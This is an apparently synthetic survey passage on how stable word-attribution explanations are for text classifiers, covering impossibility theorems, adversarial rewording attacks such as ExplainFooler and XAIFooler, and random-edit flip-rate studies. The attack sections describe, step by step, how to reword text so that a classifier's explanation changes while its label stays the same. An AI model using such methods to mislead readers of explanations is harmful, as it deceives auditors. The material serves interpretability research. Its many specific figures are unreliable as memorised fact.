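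Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every training example, with the original label and between 50% and 95% of its tokens removed. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between ways of removing words almost disappeared. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the comprehensiveness of the best explanations found by random search fell from 55.78 to 31.62, so a good part of the earlier score had come from the model's erratic behaviour on unfamiliar input. This method requires control over training, which someone auditing a finished model does not have. Hase and colleagues also do not claim that it removes the influence of the seed entirely.

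Integrated gradients has the same difficulty because it depends on how the model responds to the baseline and to blends of the baseline and the text, none of which is a sentence. A baseline made of padding tokens must also have as many tokens as the text, so a longer paraphrase has a different baseline. If the model's output differs between the two baselines, the scores add up to different totals even when the outputs for the two texts are identical.

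Shapley values need a rule for absent words too. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* describes two common ones. The conditional rule replaces absent words with what usually accompanies the remaining words, and the interventional rule replaces them independently of the remaining words. Suppose a model uses only word $a$, so $f=a$, but a second word $b$ occurs in exactly the same half of all texts. For a text with both words, the interventional rule gives $a$ a score of 1/2 and $b$ a score of 0. Under the conditional rule, the presence of $b$ implies the presence of $a$, so each gets 1/4. The interventional scores show which word the model uses, but computing them requires running the model on texts with only one of the two words, which never occur. The conditional rule avoids such texts, but as a result it gives a positive score to a word the model doesn't use. If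 a paraphrase drops $b$, the conditional scores may change even though the output of such a model would not.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a limit for a large class of methods, those that are both complete and linear, so a better method within this class would still face it. If the baseline covers several inputs, completeness uses their average output. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used version of the Shapley value, are both complete and linear.

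The theorem concerns what a user can infer from a score about the model's behaviour near an input, such as whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. It makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

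Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any number, some model in the class has that behaviour and receives that number as its score. An example with one feature shows why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. The first model is $f(x)=x$. The second rises from 0 to 1.2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.8, and then falls, passing through 1 at $x=1$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness both receive a score of 1, even though the first model's output is rising near the input and the second's is falling.

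A user who sees only the score can't tell which model he has. Bilodeau and colleagues put this in terms of a statistical test that decides between two hypotheses on the basis of the score. Its specificity and sensitivity are its chances of being right under each hypothesis, for the least favourable model, and the theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

which a coin toss also achieves.

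The theorem covers the least favourable case, so it does not imply that SHAP is wrong half the time on the networks people actually train. Training might favour models for which the scores are informative. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases at identifying the direction of a feature's effect and whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method beat guessing on images. They ran no experiments on text.

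The theorem's assumptions only partly fit text. Embeddings can vary continuously, and a baseline of zeros or padding is usually far from a word's embedding, so the theorem covers questions about small changes to that embedding. But most users ask what happens if a word is absent. The word then has only two values, present and absent, and the baseline is the alternative they are asking about, so the proof does not apply as it stands. A weaker form of the conclusion still holds, because in the table of pairs above, removing a word with a Shapley value of 1/2 can produce a drop of 0, 1/2 or 1.

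Scores are still informative for linear models. In a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient identifies without error whether the output is sensitive to a feature. One can also always query the model directly. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and one wants to know whether moving a feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. By the paper's formula, five random queries detect such a sensitivity at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features.

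Related results rest on other assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for individual features fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated, while scores for groups can succeed. This agrees with the redundancy example. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the existence of equally good models that rank the features differently, so it applies to retraining a model, not to rewording its input.

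Bilodeau and colleagues compare different models at one input. They also discuss two earlier theorems that are closer to the case of rewording, where one model is compared at two inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that a complete method cannot depend only on the weights that a piecewise linear model applies to an input. Even for $f(x)=3x$, where the weight is always 3, completeness with a zero baseline requires a score of 3 at $x=1$ and 6 at $x=2$. Completeness therefore requires some movement in the scores, which in this example matches the change in the output.

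Fokkema and colleagues showed that scores which vary continuously with the input can give the wrong advice on how to change a decision near points where the right advice reverses. For example, if $f(x)=|x|$ and a user wants a higher output, the user should increase $x$ at $x=0.01$ and decrease it at $x=-0.01$. The output is 0.01 at both points. A score that points in the right direction has to jump from one sign to the other between them, which would lower its result on a stability test.

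## Searching for rewordings that change the explanation

The functions in the previous section were invented, so they don't show how often trained language models behave this way. Between 2021 and 2023, several research groups looked for real cases by attacking text classifiers. They wrote programs that change a few words of a text and keep the changes that alter the attribution most. These programs in effect estimate the sensitivity that Yeh and colleagues defined, but they limit the search differently. The rewordings must keep the predicted label, stay close in meaning and change only a limited share of the words, instead of lying within a radius.

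The idea of searching for rewordings that change the explanation comes from attacks on predictions, where a program swaps words until the predicted label changes. According to *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025), earlier investigations of LIME followed a procedure similar to TextFooler, a popular attack of that kind.

### One attack, step by step

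*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents a program called ExplainFooler. In one of the paper's examples, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, labels the film review "a sometimes tedious film" negative with a probability of 0.98.

The program first ranks the words by how much the prediction changes when each is removed (leave-one-out) and starts with the top-ranked word, here "tedious". It then takes up to 50 candidate substitutes from the word's nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors adjusted so that synonyms lie close together.

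The program then rejects any substitute that is too distant from the original word, is a different part of speech, or moves the whole sentence too far according to a sentence encoder (a network that turns a sentence into one vector). It never replaces very common words, such as "a", or the same word twice. It also rejects candidate sentences that the classifier labels differently from the original.

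Finally, the program computes the attribution of every remaining candidate and keeps the one whose attribution differs most from the original's. In the example, it keeps "a sometimes exasperating film", which is still classified as negative with a probability of 0.97. It then repeats this for the next word. Replacing "film" with "flick" lowers the probability to 0.86, and then replacing "sometimes" with "occasionally" lowers it to 0.57.

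Sinha and colleagues tried two distances. One is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two lists of scores. The other is the shift in the scores' centre of mass,

$$\frac{\sum_t t\,s_t}{\sum_t s_t}$$

where $t$ is a token's position. In the example the centre moves by 0.82 of a position after the first swap, and the next two swaps only raise this to 0.92 and 0.95. Most of the movement therefore came while the model was still as confident as before. The centre of mass is a rather poor guide, though. If some scores are negative, the denominator can be close to zero, and then a tiny change in the scores moves the centre a long way.

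Because the program chooses a replacement for one word before moving to the next, it examines at most 150 candidates for three words, out of 125,000 possible combinations. It can miss the rewording that changes the attribution most, so its results are a lower limit on how far the attribution can move. Even with only 150 candidates, LIME would need 75,000 runs of the model at 500 masked copies per explanation.

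### What the attacks found

Sinha and colleagues attacked integrated gradients and LIME on DistilBERT, RoBERTa (a more thoroughly pretrained relative of BERT), and a BERT they trained on TextFooler's adversarial examples to make its labels harder to flip. The table gives the average rank correlation between the attribution scores before and after rewording, for film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset with fewer than 10% of the words changed, which means one word in a 15-word sentence. For the random columns, they picked any candidate that passed the filters, regardless of its effect on the attribution.

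| Model | Integrated gradients, search | Integrated gradients, random | LIME, search | LIME, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| BERT, adversarially trained | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The search columns use the Euclidean distance. With 40% to 50% of the words changed, the search lowered the correlation for integrated gradients on DistilBERT to 0.31, compared with 0.47 for random choice.

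Falling confidence does not explain these results. Replacing four words lowered DistilBERT's average confidence on SST-2 from 0.97 to 0.82 but left RoBERTa's at 0.98. RoBERTa's attributions still moved about as much as DistilBERT's when few words changed.

The adversarially trained BERT had the least stable attributions of the three models in most of these tests. On news articles from the AG News dataset, its correlation for integrated gradients under the search was 0.38, compared with 0.81 for DistilBERT. Because the comparison did not include an ordinary BERT, it is unclear whether training a model to keep its labels makes its attributions less stable. A safer conclusion is that robust labels do not guarantee stable attributions.

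In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) ran a broader test on five datasets and six kinds of network, three of them transformers. Their program, TextExplanationFooler, attacked gradient saliency, integrated gradients and attention weights (the numbers that determine how much each position draws on the others). It ranks words by how much the attribution changes when a word's embedding is set to zero, and considers 15 synonyms for each word. It changed attributions more than random substitution did for every dataset, model and attribution method. For saliency and integrated gradients, no network was clearly more robust than the rest.

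They also randomised each half of the procedure separately. Randomly choosing which words to replace made the attack only slightly weaker, while randomly choosing the synonyms made it almost as weak as a fully random attack. The choice of synonym apparently matters more than the choice of word to replace.

For LIME, the effect of a rewording has to be compared with the noise floor, so Burger, Chen and Le measured that first in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023). They criticised the earlier attack for using only 500 masked copies, which exaggerates LIME's instability, and for replacing the words that the explanation ranked highest, which naturally changes it. Their program, XAIFooler, does not replace the top-ranked words and uses between 1,500 and 4,500 copies, depending on the length of the texts. In one patient's description, it changed "gets worse" to "becomes worse" and "regularly"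 to "consistently". The predicted diagnosis stayed the same, but "joint", in "joint pain", fell from third place to eleventh in the explanation.

The table shows the share of the top $k$ words that were still in the top $k$ afterwards, for DistilBERT:

| Texts | $k$ | No edit | Random swaps | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, about 230 tokens | 5 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Symptom descriptions, about 29 tokens | 3 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
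| Tweets, about 11 tokens | 2 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

For film reviews, 25% of the top words dropped out of the explanation after the search reworded the text, but 17% dropped out when LIME ran again on the unchanged text. Random word swaps did not raise that 17%. For tweets, random swaps changed the explanation almost as much as the search did. Two or three changed words are a large part of an 11-word tweet, and the random swaps may also have replaced top words, which the search was not allowed to change.

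All these attacks targeted classifiers that are small by current standards. The largest in Ivankay and colleagues' experiments has about 125 million parameters. The results do not necessarily apply to decoder models that write long answers. Keeping a whole answer unchanged is a stricter condition than keeping one of two labels unchanged, so it would rule out many rewordings. But a long prompt also has many more words to replace.

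### Do the substitutes change the meaning?

An attribution should change when the meaning of the text changes, and some of the published rewordings do change the meaning. In one news item, TextExplanationFooler replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", the name of a different politician. The classifier still labelled the item as world news, with a probability of 0.97, but the correlation between the attributions before and after the replacement was −0.07. "Tedious" and "exasperating" are closer in meaning, but a film can be one without being the other.

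Other substitutions keep the meaning but produce unnatural English. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, give the example of a tweet about dogs in which "while i play tennis" became "while i toy tennis". Replacing that one word raised LIME's weight for "tennis" from 0.04 to 3.04 and moved it from seventh place to first. But people do not write "toy tennis", and an attack that produces strange sentences can exploit the erratic responses to unfamiliar text that Hase and colleagues found.

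Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and it rose in all these tests. The reworded SST-2 sentences that Sinha and colleagues selected averaged about 286, against 131 for the originals. XAIFooler roughly doubled the perplexity of film reviews for DistilBERT, from 33 to 67, and quadrupled it for the symptom descriptions, from 12 to 47.

One reply is to make the attack pay for the distance it travels. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, define the instability of an attribution at a text $s$ as

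$$k(s)=\max_{\tilde s}\frac{d\big(A(\tilde s),A(s)\big)}{d_s(\tilde s,s)}$$

where $A(s)$ is the attribution of $s$, $\tilde s$ is a rewording that keeps the label, $d$ is a distance between attributions, and $d_s$ is the distance between the two texts, based on a sentence encoder or on the increase in perplexity. A large change in the scores now counts for little if the text has also changed a lot. They take substitutes from a masked language model, which fills a gap with words that suit the context, and call the program TransformerExplanationAttack.

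For the sentence "press the delete key", the older program produced "newspaper the delete key" (correlation 0.6, $k$ = 1.1), and the new one produced "hit the delete key" (correlation −0.05, $k$ = 30). Although its rewordings were more natural, the new program raised the estimated instability across all edit sizes, by 30% to 50% for most combinations of model and method when distance was measured with an encoder, and by 50% to 150% when it was measured with perplexity.

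The ratio $k$ is only reliable if the distance in its denominator is measured well. In a sports headline, the new program changed "week" to "playoffs" and "streak" to "steelers", the name of a football team, and the encoder gave the two versions a similarity of 0.97. When distances are this small, replacing an encoder that gives a similarity of 0.96 with one that gives 0.98 halves the distance and doubles $k$.

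A stronger form of the objection is that the search favors changes of meaning, because substitutes that pass the filters but subtly change the sense are likely to move the attribution most. Burger and colleagues' figures are evidence against this, though they depend on an encoder's measure of similarity. For DistilBERT, XAIFooler's rewordings were as similar to the originals as random rewordings were for film reviews (both 0.89) and more similar for tweets (0.89 against 0.81). Examples such as "press" to "hit" and "gets" to "becomes" are better evidence, because anyone can check them without an encoder.

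The objection rules out many of the examples but does not refute the finding. It is still unclear why the scores change. The model may be using different evidence after the rewording, as Ju and colleagues' two-stage model did, and the attacks maximise the change in scores whatever its cause.

An explanation can also change partly because of how the attribution method handles repeated words. In another of Burger and colleagues' examples, from a test on hate speech, XAIFooler replaced "think" with "thinking", a word that already appeared in the tweet, and "thinking" rose from fifth place to first. LIME removes all copies of a word together, so the score for "thinking" now covered two places in the text, which accounts for at least part of the rise.

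### Does a strict measure exaggerate the damage?

Burger and colleagues later examined the similarity measures used to judge such attacks. One of their examples changes "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked" in a description of heartburn. The similarity between the explanations for the original and reworded texts ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure.

To see how much this matters, Burger and colleagues attacked LIME on DistilBERT in batches of 50 texts, counting an attack as successful if it pushed the similarity below a threshold. In a follow-up, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, rescored the results with measures that treat a word and its substitute as a partial match. The table gives success rates at a threshold of 50%:

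| Measure | Symptoms, plain | Symptoms, with synonyms | Tweets, plain | Tweets, with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Jaccard | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Spearman's footrule | 0.92 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.5$ | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.9$ | 0.08 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |

Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word has moved. Rank-biased overlap compares the top word, then the top two, then the top three, and gives each comparison less weight than the one before:

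$$(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{:d}\cap B_{:d}|}{d}$$

Here $A_{:d}$ and $B_{:d}$ are the $d$ highest-ranking words in the two explanations. With $p=0.5$, half the weight depends on whether the top word is the same, so swapping only the first two words lowers the similarity by 0.5.

LIME appears to fail almost always or almost never, depending on the row. The high rates for Jaccard and the footrule arise largely because a replaced word counts as missing from the second explanation. If a text has $n$ different words and the attack replaces $m$ of them with new ones, the Jaccard overlap of the full lists is at most $(n-m)/(n+m)$. Replacing 17% of the words, the average for successful Jaccard attacks on symptom descriptions at this threshold, lowers the overlap to 0.71 even if no score changes.

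The plain footrule adds a penalty of half the list's length for a missing word. The new version finds the word's substitute, counts the places between the two, and divides by their similarity, which can only make the count larger. The improvement therefore comes entirely from matching the two words, not from how similar they are.

The formula printed for Kendall's tau could also explain the success rates in the Kendall row. Kendall's tau normally counts pairs of words whose order has reversed, and both papers describe it this way, but the formula they print counts positions where the two lists have different words. If the last of ten words moves to the top, 9 of the 45 pairs reverse, but all ten positions differ. Taken literally, the formula would give the two lists a score of complete dissimilarity, and LIME's sampling noise alone could produce that score. Burger and colleagues attribute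 these success rates to the noise and reject the measure, but their result may be little evidence about the standard Kendall's tau.

A symptom description about headaches shows the exaggeration. Before the attack, "headaches" had a weight of 2.80 and the next-highest word had 0.30. The attack reached the 30% threshold after seven replacements, including "agony relievers" for "pain relievers", but "headaches" still ranked first, with 3.06, and the next-highest word had 0.27. A bar chart of these weights would look almost the same before and after the attack.

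This objection mostly doesn't apply to the attacks of 2021 and 2022. Sinha and colleagues and Ivankay and colleagues compared scores position by position, so "tedious" and "exasperating" already counted as the same place in the sentence. The rescoring also doesn't prove that the instability was an illusion, because the synonym-weighted figures come from attacks that had searched under the plain measures. An attack that searched under a weighted measure might well succeed more often. Under rank-biased overlap with $p=0.5$, matching synonyms made no difference at this threshold, and the attack still succeeded on 24% of the symptom descriptions and 40% of the tweets.

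### How much a worst case says about ordinary rewordings

A successful search proves that at least one rewording within the limits changes the explanation, but it doesn't measure how many do. If 100 candidates pass the filters for each text and each independently has a 1% chance of changing the top word, the search will succeed for 63% of texts, even though a randomly chosen candidate would change the top word only 1% of the time. At 5% per candidate, the search would succeed for 99% of texts.

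With LIME, the search can also appear to succeed by chance. Suppose no substitute has any effect, and the similarity between two runs on the same text averages 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the similarities are normally distributed, the lowest of 100 will be about 0.72 on average. A program that keeps the most different explanation would report this low similarity as an effect of the rewording, unless it recomputed the explanation for the selected rewording with fresh masks. Comparing an attack with a single rerun on the unedited text doesn't correct for this.

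The random columns are closer to ordinary use. In Sinha and colleagues' test of integrated gradients on DistilBERT, the search lowered the correlation by 0.35 from a perfect 1, and random choice lowered it by 0.20, more than half as much. Even the random choices differ from ordinary paraphrases, because ExplainFooler starts with the words that matter most to the prediction, and a word picked at random from a list of neighbours is often one no writer would choose.

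The worst case matters when the writer of a text wants to mislead people who read the explanation. Such a writer needs only one rewording that works, and may not need access to the model. Ivankay and colleagues found that rewordings made for one model or attribution method also changed the explanations from others, more than random swaps did but much less than a direct attack. They also listed the most frequent replacements from half of their test texts and applied them to the other half without running the model, which still lowered the correlations. The replacements range from ones readers would miss, such as "decent" for "good", to ones most would notice, such as "cinematographic" for "movie".

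## Ordinary edits to a text being classified

Most people who reword a message are not trying to mislead anyone. They mistype a letter, leave out a word, or write "film" instead of "movie". Researchers can measure the effect of such edits by making them at random, rather than searching for particular ones, and counting how many explanations change. Zhang and colleagues did this for six text classifiers, including decoder models with up to 70 billion parameters, far more than the attacked models had.

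They took 200 test texts from each of three datasets: SST-2, AG News and IMDB, which contains full-length film reviews. They swapped neighbouring characters, deleted characters, replaced words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, deleted words, shuffled words within a short stretch, and translated the whole text into German and back. They ran each kind of edit at three severities, 5%, 10% and 20% of the characters or words. Across six models, this gives 64,800 comparisons, but they are based on only 600 different texts.

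The attribution method was leave-one-out, with the probability of the predicted label as the target. For the decoders, the edits left the fixed prompt around each text unchanged. The table lists the flip rates and, in the last column, label consistency, the share of cases in which the label stayed the same.

| Model | Parameters | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB | Average | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
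| BERT | 110 million | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.475 | 0.992 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.282 | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.465 | 1.000 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 billion | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.147 | 0.961 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.150 | 0.963 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 14 billion | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.159 | 0.119 | 0.968 |
| Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.083 | 0.985 |

The encoders averaged 0.470 and the decoders 0.125, 73% lower. The kind of edit mattered even more. The figures for characters in the next table are approximate because they come from subtracting the other rows from the averages.

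| Edit | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Word deletion | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Word shuffling | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Character swaps and deletions | about 0.6 | about 0.15 |
| Synonyms and back-translation | 0.027–0.030 | 0.021–0.022 |

Flips that come with a changed label don't indicate instability, but they don't explain the gap between the model families. Zhang and colleagues report that the encoders' top word changed in nearly half of the cases where the label stayed the same. For the decoders, we can bound this rate using the last column of the first table. Qwen 7B changed its label in 3.9% of cases. If the top word changed in all of those, the flip rate in the remaining cases was (0.147 − 0.039)/0.961, or 11%. If it changed in none of them, the rate was 15%. The same calculation gives between 7% and 8% for Llama 70B.

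### What the flip rates count

The severities are not comparable across types of edit. Deleting 5% of the words leaves the other 95% intact, but deleting 5% of the characters damages about 23% of five-letter words, since $1-0.95^5\approx0.23$. Deleting 20% of the characters damages 67% of them, and few people make that many typing errors. Typing errors also moved hidden states further than paraphrases did in Liu and Chu's tests, so a high flip rate for character edits is not surprising.

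Deleting words forces some flips that are not failures of the attribution method, because when an edit removes the top word, another word has to take its place. An edit that removes a random 20% of the words removes the top word 20% of the time. Averaged over the three severities, this happens in up to 12% of cases, which could account for more than half of the decoders' flip rate of 0.198 under word deletion.

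A more serious problem is that the published formula compares positions instead of words. Suppose an edit deletes $m$ words other than the top word and leaves the ranking of the remaining words unchanged. The top word keeps its position only if all the deleted words came after it. If it is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, the probability of this is $1/(m+1)$. The formula therefore counts a flip 50% of the time when one word is deleted, and 92% of the time when 11 words are deleted, or 5% of a 230-word film review.

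The decoders' results don't fit this. Their average flip rate under word deletion was 0.198, so their rate on IMDB was below 0.6 even if they had no flips on SST-2 and AG News. Either the code matched words, contrary to the formula, or the decoders' top word was usually near the start of the text.

Ties could explain the odd placement of a top word near the start. When several words share the highest score, Zhang and colleagues use a fixed rule, such as choosing the leftmost. A large decoder may be so certain of its label that removing any single word from a long review leaves the probability at 1, to the available precision. Every word then scores zero, the first word ranks highest both before and after the edit, and the comparison counts as stable. More confident models would have more ties, so ties could produce a trend with model size even if the attributions contained no information.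 This is speculation, but counting the ties would show whether it happened.

Position matters less for shuffling, which moves at most 20% of the words. Counting every moved top word as a flip would therefore add at most about 0.12 to the flip rate on average. That is roughly half of the decoders' 0.221, but only a small part of the encoders' 0.692.

Zhang and colleagues round the number of edited words down, so some of the "edited" texts are unchanged. At 5% severity this happens to texts of fewer than 20 words, and at 10% to texts of fewer than 10. The four-word review "a sometimes tedious film" would be unchanged at all three severities of word deletion. SST-2 has many short sentences, and a deterministic method can't produce a flip on an unedited text, so the rounding lowers the flip rates on SST-2. It lowers them for every model, so it shouldn't favour one family much.

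Rounding can't explain the very low rates for synonyms and back-translation, because most texts in AG News and IMDB are long enough and back-translation always works on the whole text. A flip rate of 0.03 means that after translation into German and back, 97% of the texts kept their top word in the same position or, if the code matched words, kept the same top word. A translator that turns "tedious" into "langweilig" could easily return "boring", and a long review would rarely come back with exactly the same number of words before the top word.

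The most likely explanation is that many texts came back unchanged, but the paper doesn't report how many. The three severities of back-translation may also be the same edit counted three times, since the translation step has no severity setting.

The figure for synonyms is hard to believe for a similar reason. It would mean that an encoder whose top word changes in most texts with typing errors keeps the same top word in 97% of texts with replaced words. Yet random synonym swaps clearly changed the attributions in Sinha and colleagues' tests. The low rates are therefore poor evidence that harmless paraphrases leave attributions unchanged.

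### An encoder that never changes its label

RoBERTa's label consistency was 1.000 on each of the three datasets, so at most one of the 3,600 labels in each dataset changed. Yet deleting two random words from a ten-word review with a single negative word removes that word 20% of the time, and a trained classifier should then change its label fairly often. Llama 70B changed about 80 of its 3,600 labels on SST-2.

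Yin and colleagues measured how much deleting tokens from SST-2 sentences changed the output score of their fine-tuned BERT. The score fell by 0.202 on average when they deleted random tokens and by 0.562 when they deleted the tokens that LIME ranked highest. Their test may delete a larger share of each text, so the comparison is only rough.

A classifier that gives every text the same label has a consistency of exactly 1.000, and it is easy to build one by accident. The pretrained RoBERTa-base has no sentiment classification layer, so the user has to add one, and this layer starts with random weights. Without fine-tuning, the classifier's probabilities hardly depend on the text. Leave-one-out then ranks words by tiny, meaningless differences in probability, and almost any edit can change which word ranks first. Zhang and colleagues identify their encoders only as BERT-base and RoBERTa-base,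 and they neither describe any fine-tuning nor report the encoders' accuracy.

There are reasons to doubt this explanation. BERT's labels changed in about 1% of cases on AG News and IMDB. Zhang and colleagues also describe label consistency as "accuracy stability". If they compared accuracies rather than individual labels, changes in opposite directions would cancel out, and the limits calculated above for unchanged labels would no longer hold. They also report, without figures, that encoders in personnel and compliance work were accurate enough for use, but auditors objected to their explanations because correcting a typo changed the stated reason.

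If the encoders were untrained, the rate of 0.470 is not evidence of how a fine-tuned BERT behaves in use, and the 73% reduction mostly measures the difference between a trained model and an untrained one. The decoders' flip rates would not be affected. Each encoder's accuracy on the unedited texts would show whether it had been trained.

### Are larger decoders more stable?

Among the decoders, the average flip rate falls 44%, from 0.149 for the two smallest to 0.083 for Llama 70B. Zhang and colleagues present this as a benefit of scale. They recommend the largest models for regulated uses, although they put the cost of these models at 636 times that of BERT, and that of the small decoders at 64 times.

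Only two comparisons hold the model family fixed. Llama 70B had a lower flip rate than Llama 8B on all three datasets, which is consistent with an effect of model size. The evidence from Qwen is weaker, since going from 7 to 14 billion parameters lowered the flip rate from 0.127 to 0.051 on AG News, but only from 0.148 to 0.146 on SST-2 and from 0.168 to 0.159 on IMDB. With 200 texts per dataset, the last two differences could easily be chance.

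The comparison between encoders and decoders can't separate architecture from size, because the smallest decoder has 56 times as many parameters as the larger encoder. Zhang and colleagues argue that architecture explains the advantage, since Qwen 7B and Llama 8B have almost the same flip rate. But two decoders of about the same size should have similar flip rates whether architecture or size is responsible. The researchers acknowledge that their study does not fully isolate architecture from size, and that a clean test would need smaller decoders or larger encoders.

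Older results suggest that there is no simple rule. Yin and colleagues compared BERT with a BiLSTM, a type of recurrent network that predates transformers. For a variant of leave-one-out that replaces a word instead of deleting it, the BiLSTM's attributions were more stable on all three datasets, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.82 against 0.60 to 0.66 for BERT. These are worst-case figures, so they don't directly contradict Zhang and colleagues' results for random edits. In another result that favours an encoder, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reports more agreement between copies of BERT fine-tuned with different random seeds than between copies of Pythia, a decoder.

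### Gradient and Shapley methods

Zhang and colleagues assumed that a user sees only a model's outputs, so they tested no gradient methods. They did compare leave-one-out with LIME, but only on a restricted set of cases whose flip rates don't match the main averages. The most recent studies of a wider range of methods date from 2021 and 2022 and used models the size of BERT.

Zaman and Belinkov (2022) use translation as the edit in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They fine-tuned two multilingual encoders on English examples of natural language inference, in which the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They gave the models the same sentence pairs in English and in Bulgarian, German, Spanish or French. A word-alignment program matched the translated words to the English ones, and each English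 word was assigned the sum of its counterparts' attribution scores. For example, "8pm" was assigned the sum of the scores for "20" and "Uhr" in the German text. They then calculated the rank correlation between these summed scores and the model's scores for the English text.

This keeps incomplete sentences out of the comparison. It also solves the matching problem that Zhang and colleagues leave open, to the extent that the alignment program is correct. The table lists the correlations next to those from Yin and colleagues' synonym search on BERT. For translation, the figures for gradient times input and integrated gradients use signed scores.

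| Method | Worst synonyms, SST-2 | Worst synonyms, Yelp reviews | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.850 | 0.798 | 0.566 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.188 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.604 | 0.662 | 0.148 |
| Gradient times input | 0.336 | 0.559 | 0.059 |
| LIME | 0.458 | 0.002 | 0.042 |
| Shapley value, sampled | not tested | not tested | 0.228 |

Gradient saliency is the most stable of these methods in every column, and LIME is the least stable or close to it. The synonym search exploits LIME's sampling noise, but LIME also does badly on the translation test, which involves no search.

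How an attribution method's numbers are combined matters as much as the method itself. Gradient times input produces a number for each of an embedding's hundreds of components. Averaging these numbers, which gives the same ranking as the dot product, yields a correlation across translations of 0.059. Taking the length of the vector instead yields 0.720, the highest of all. A length has no sign, so a word that supports the label in English and counts against it in German can still receive similar scores in both.

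Zaman and Belinkov treat a high correlation as evidence of faithfulness, relying on the assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg described. Their own result for layer activation is evidence against this. The method scores a token by its activations inside the network and ignores the output being explained, yet using lengths it reached the second-highest correlation, 0.697. A method can therefore agree well across translations because it reflects properties of the words, regardless of what the model does with them.

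Their average also covers all sentence pairs, including those in which the model gave the two versions different labels. This may be one reason correlations were lower in languages the models handled badly (0.14 for Thai, 0.25 for Urdu and 0.27 for Swahili) than in the four main languages (0.36 to 0.41). When the target was the loss for the correct label, which is the same in both languages, the correlation rose from 0.148 to 0.205 for leave-one-out and from 0.228 to 0.274 for the Shapley value.

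Yin and colleagues proposed a further test, which they call sensitivity, although it differs from the measure of that name in Yeh and colleagues' work. It takes the tokens that an attribution ranks highest and looks for the smallest change to their embeddings that changes the prediction,

$$\epsilon=\min\lVert\delta\rVert_F\quad\text{such that}\quad f(e+\delta)\neq y$$

where $f$ here gives the predicted label, $y$ is the original label, and $\delta$ is zero for all other tokens. A small $\epsilon$ means that the attribution found tokens on which the prediction depends closely. On SST-2, gradient saliency scored 0.546, LIME 0.626, leave-one-out 0.655 and random scores 0.853. LIME was best at finding words whose deletion lowers the output, so the better method depends on whether one deletes words or nudges them.

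Yin and colleagues also designed a method for this test. It takes several small steps that lower the model's output score and records how far each token's embedding has moved. On SST-2, it scored 0.542 for sensitivity and 0.853 for stability, hardly different from the plain gradient's 0.546 and 0.850. Even this small advantage may arise because the test uses the same kind of stepwise search. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that when stability is low, further analysis is needed to determine whether the model or the attribution method is responsible.

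No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared gradient or Shapley scores for a classified text with those for its own paraphrase in a large decoder. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) come close in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*. They applied SHAP to BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, using SST-2 and IMDB texts and versions of them with WordNet synonyms. But their stability score is the average cosine similarity between the explanations of different texts with the same label, calculated separately for the originals and the paraphrases.

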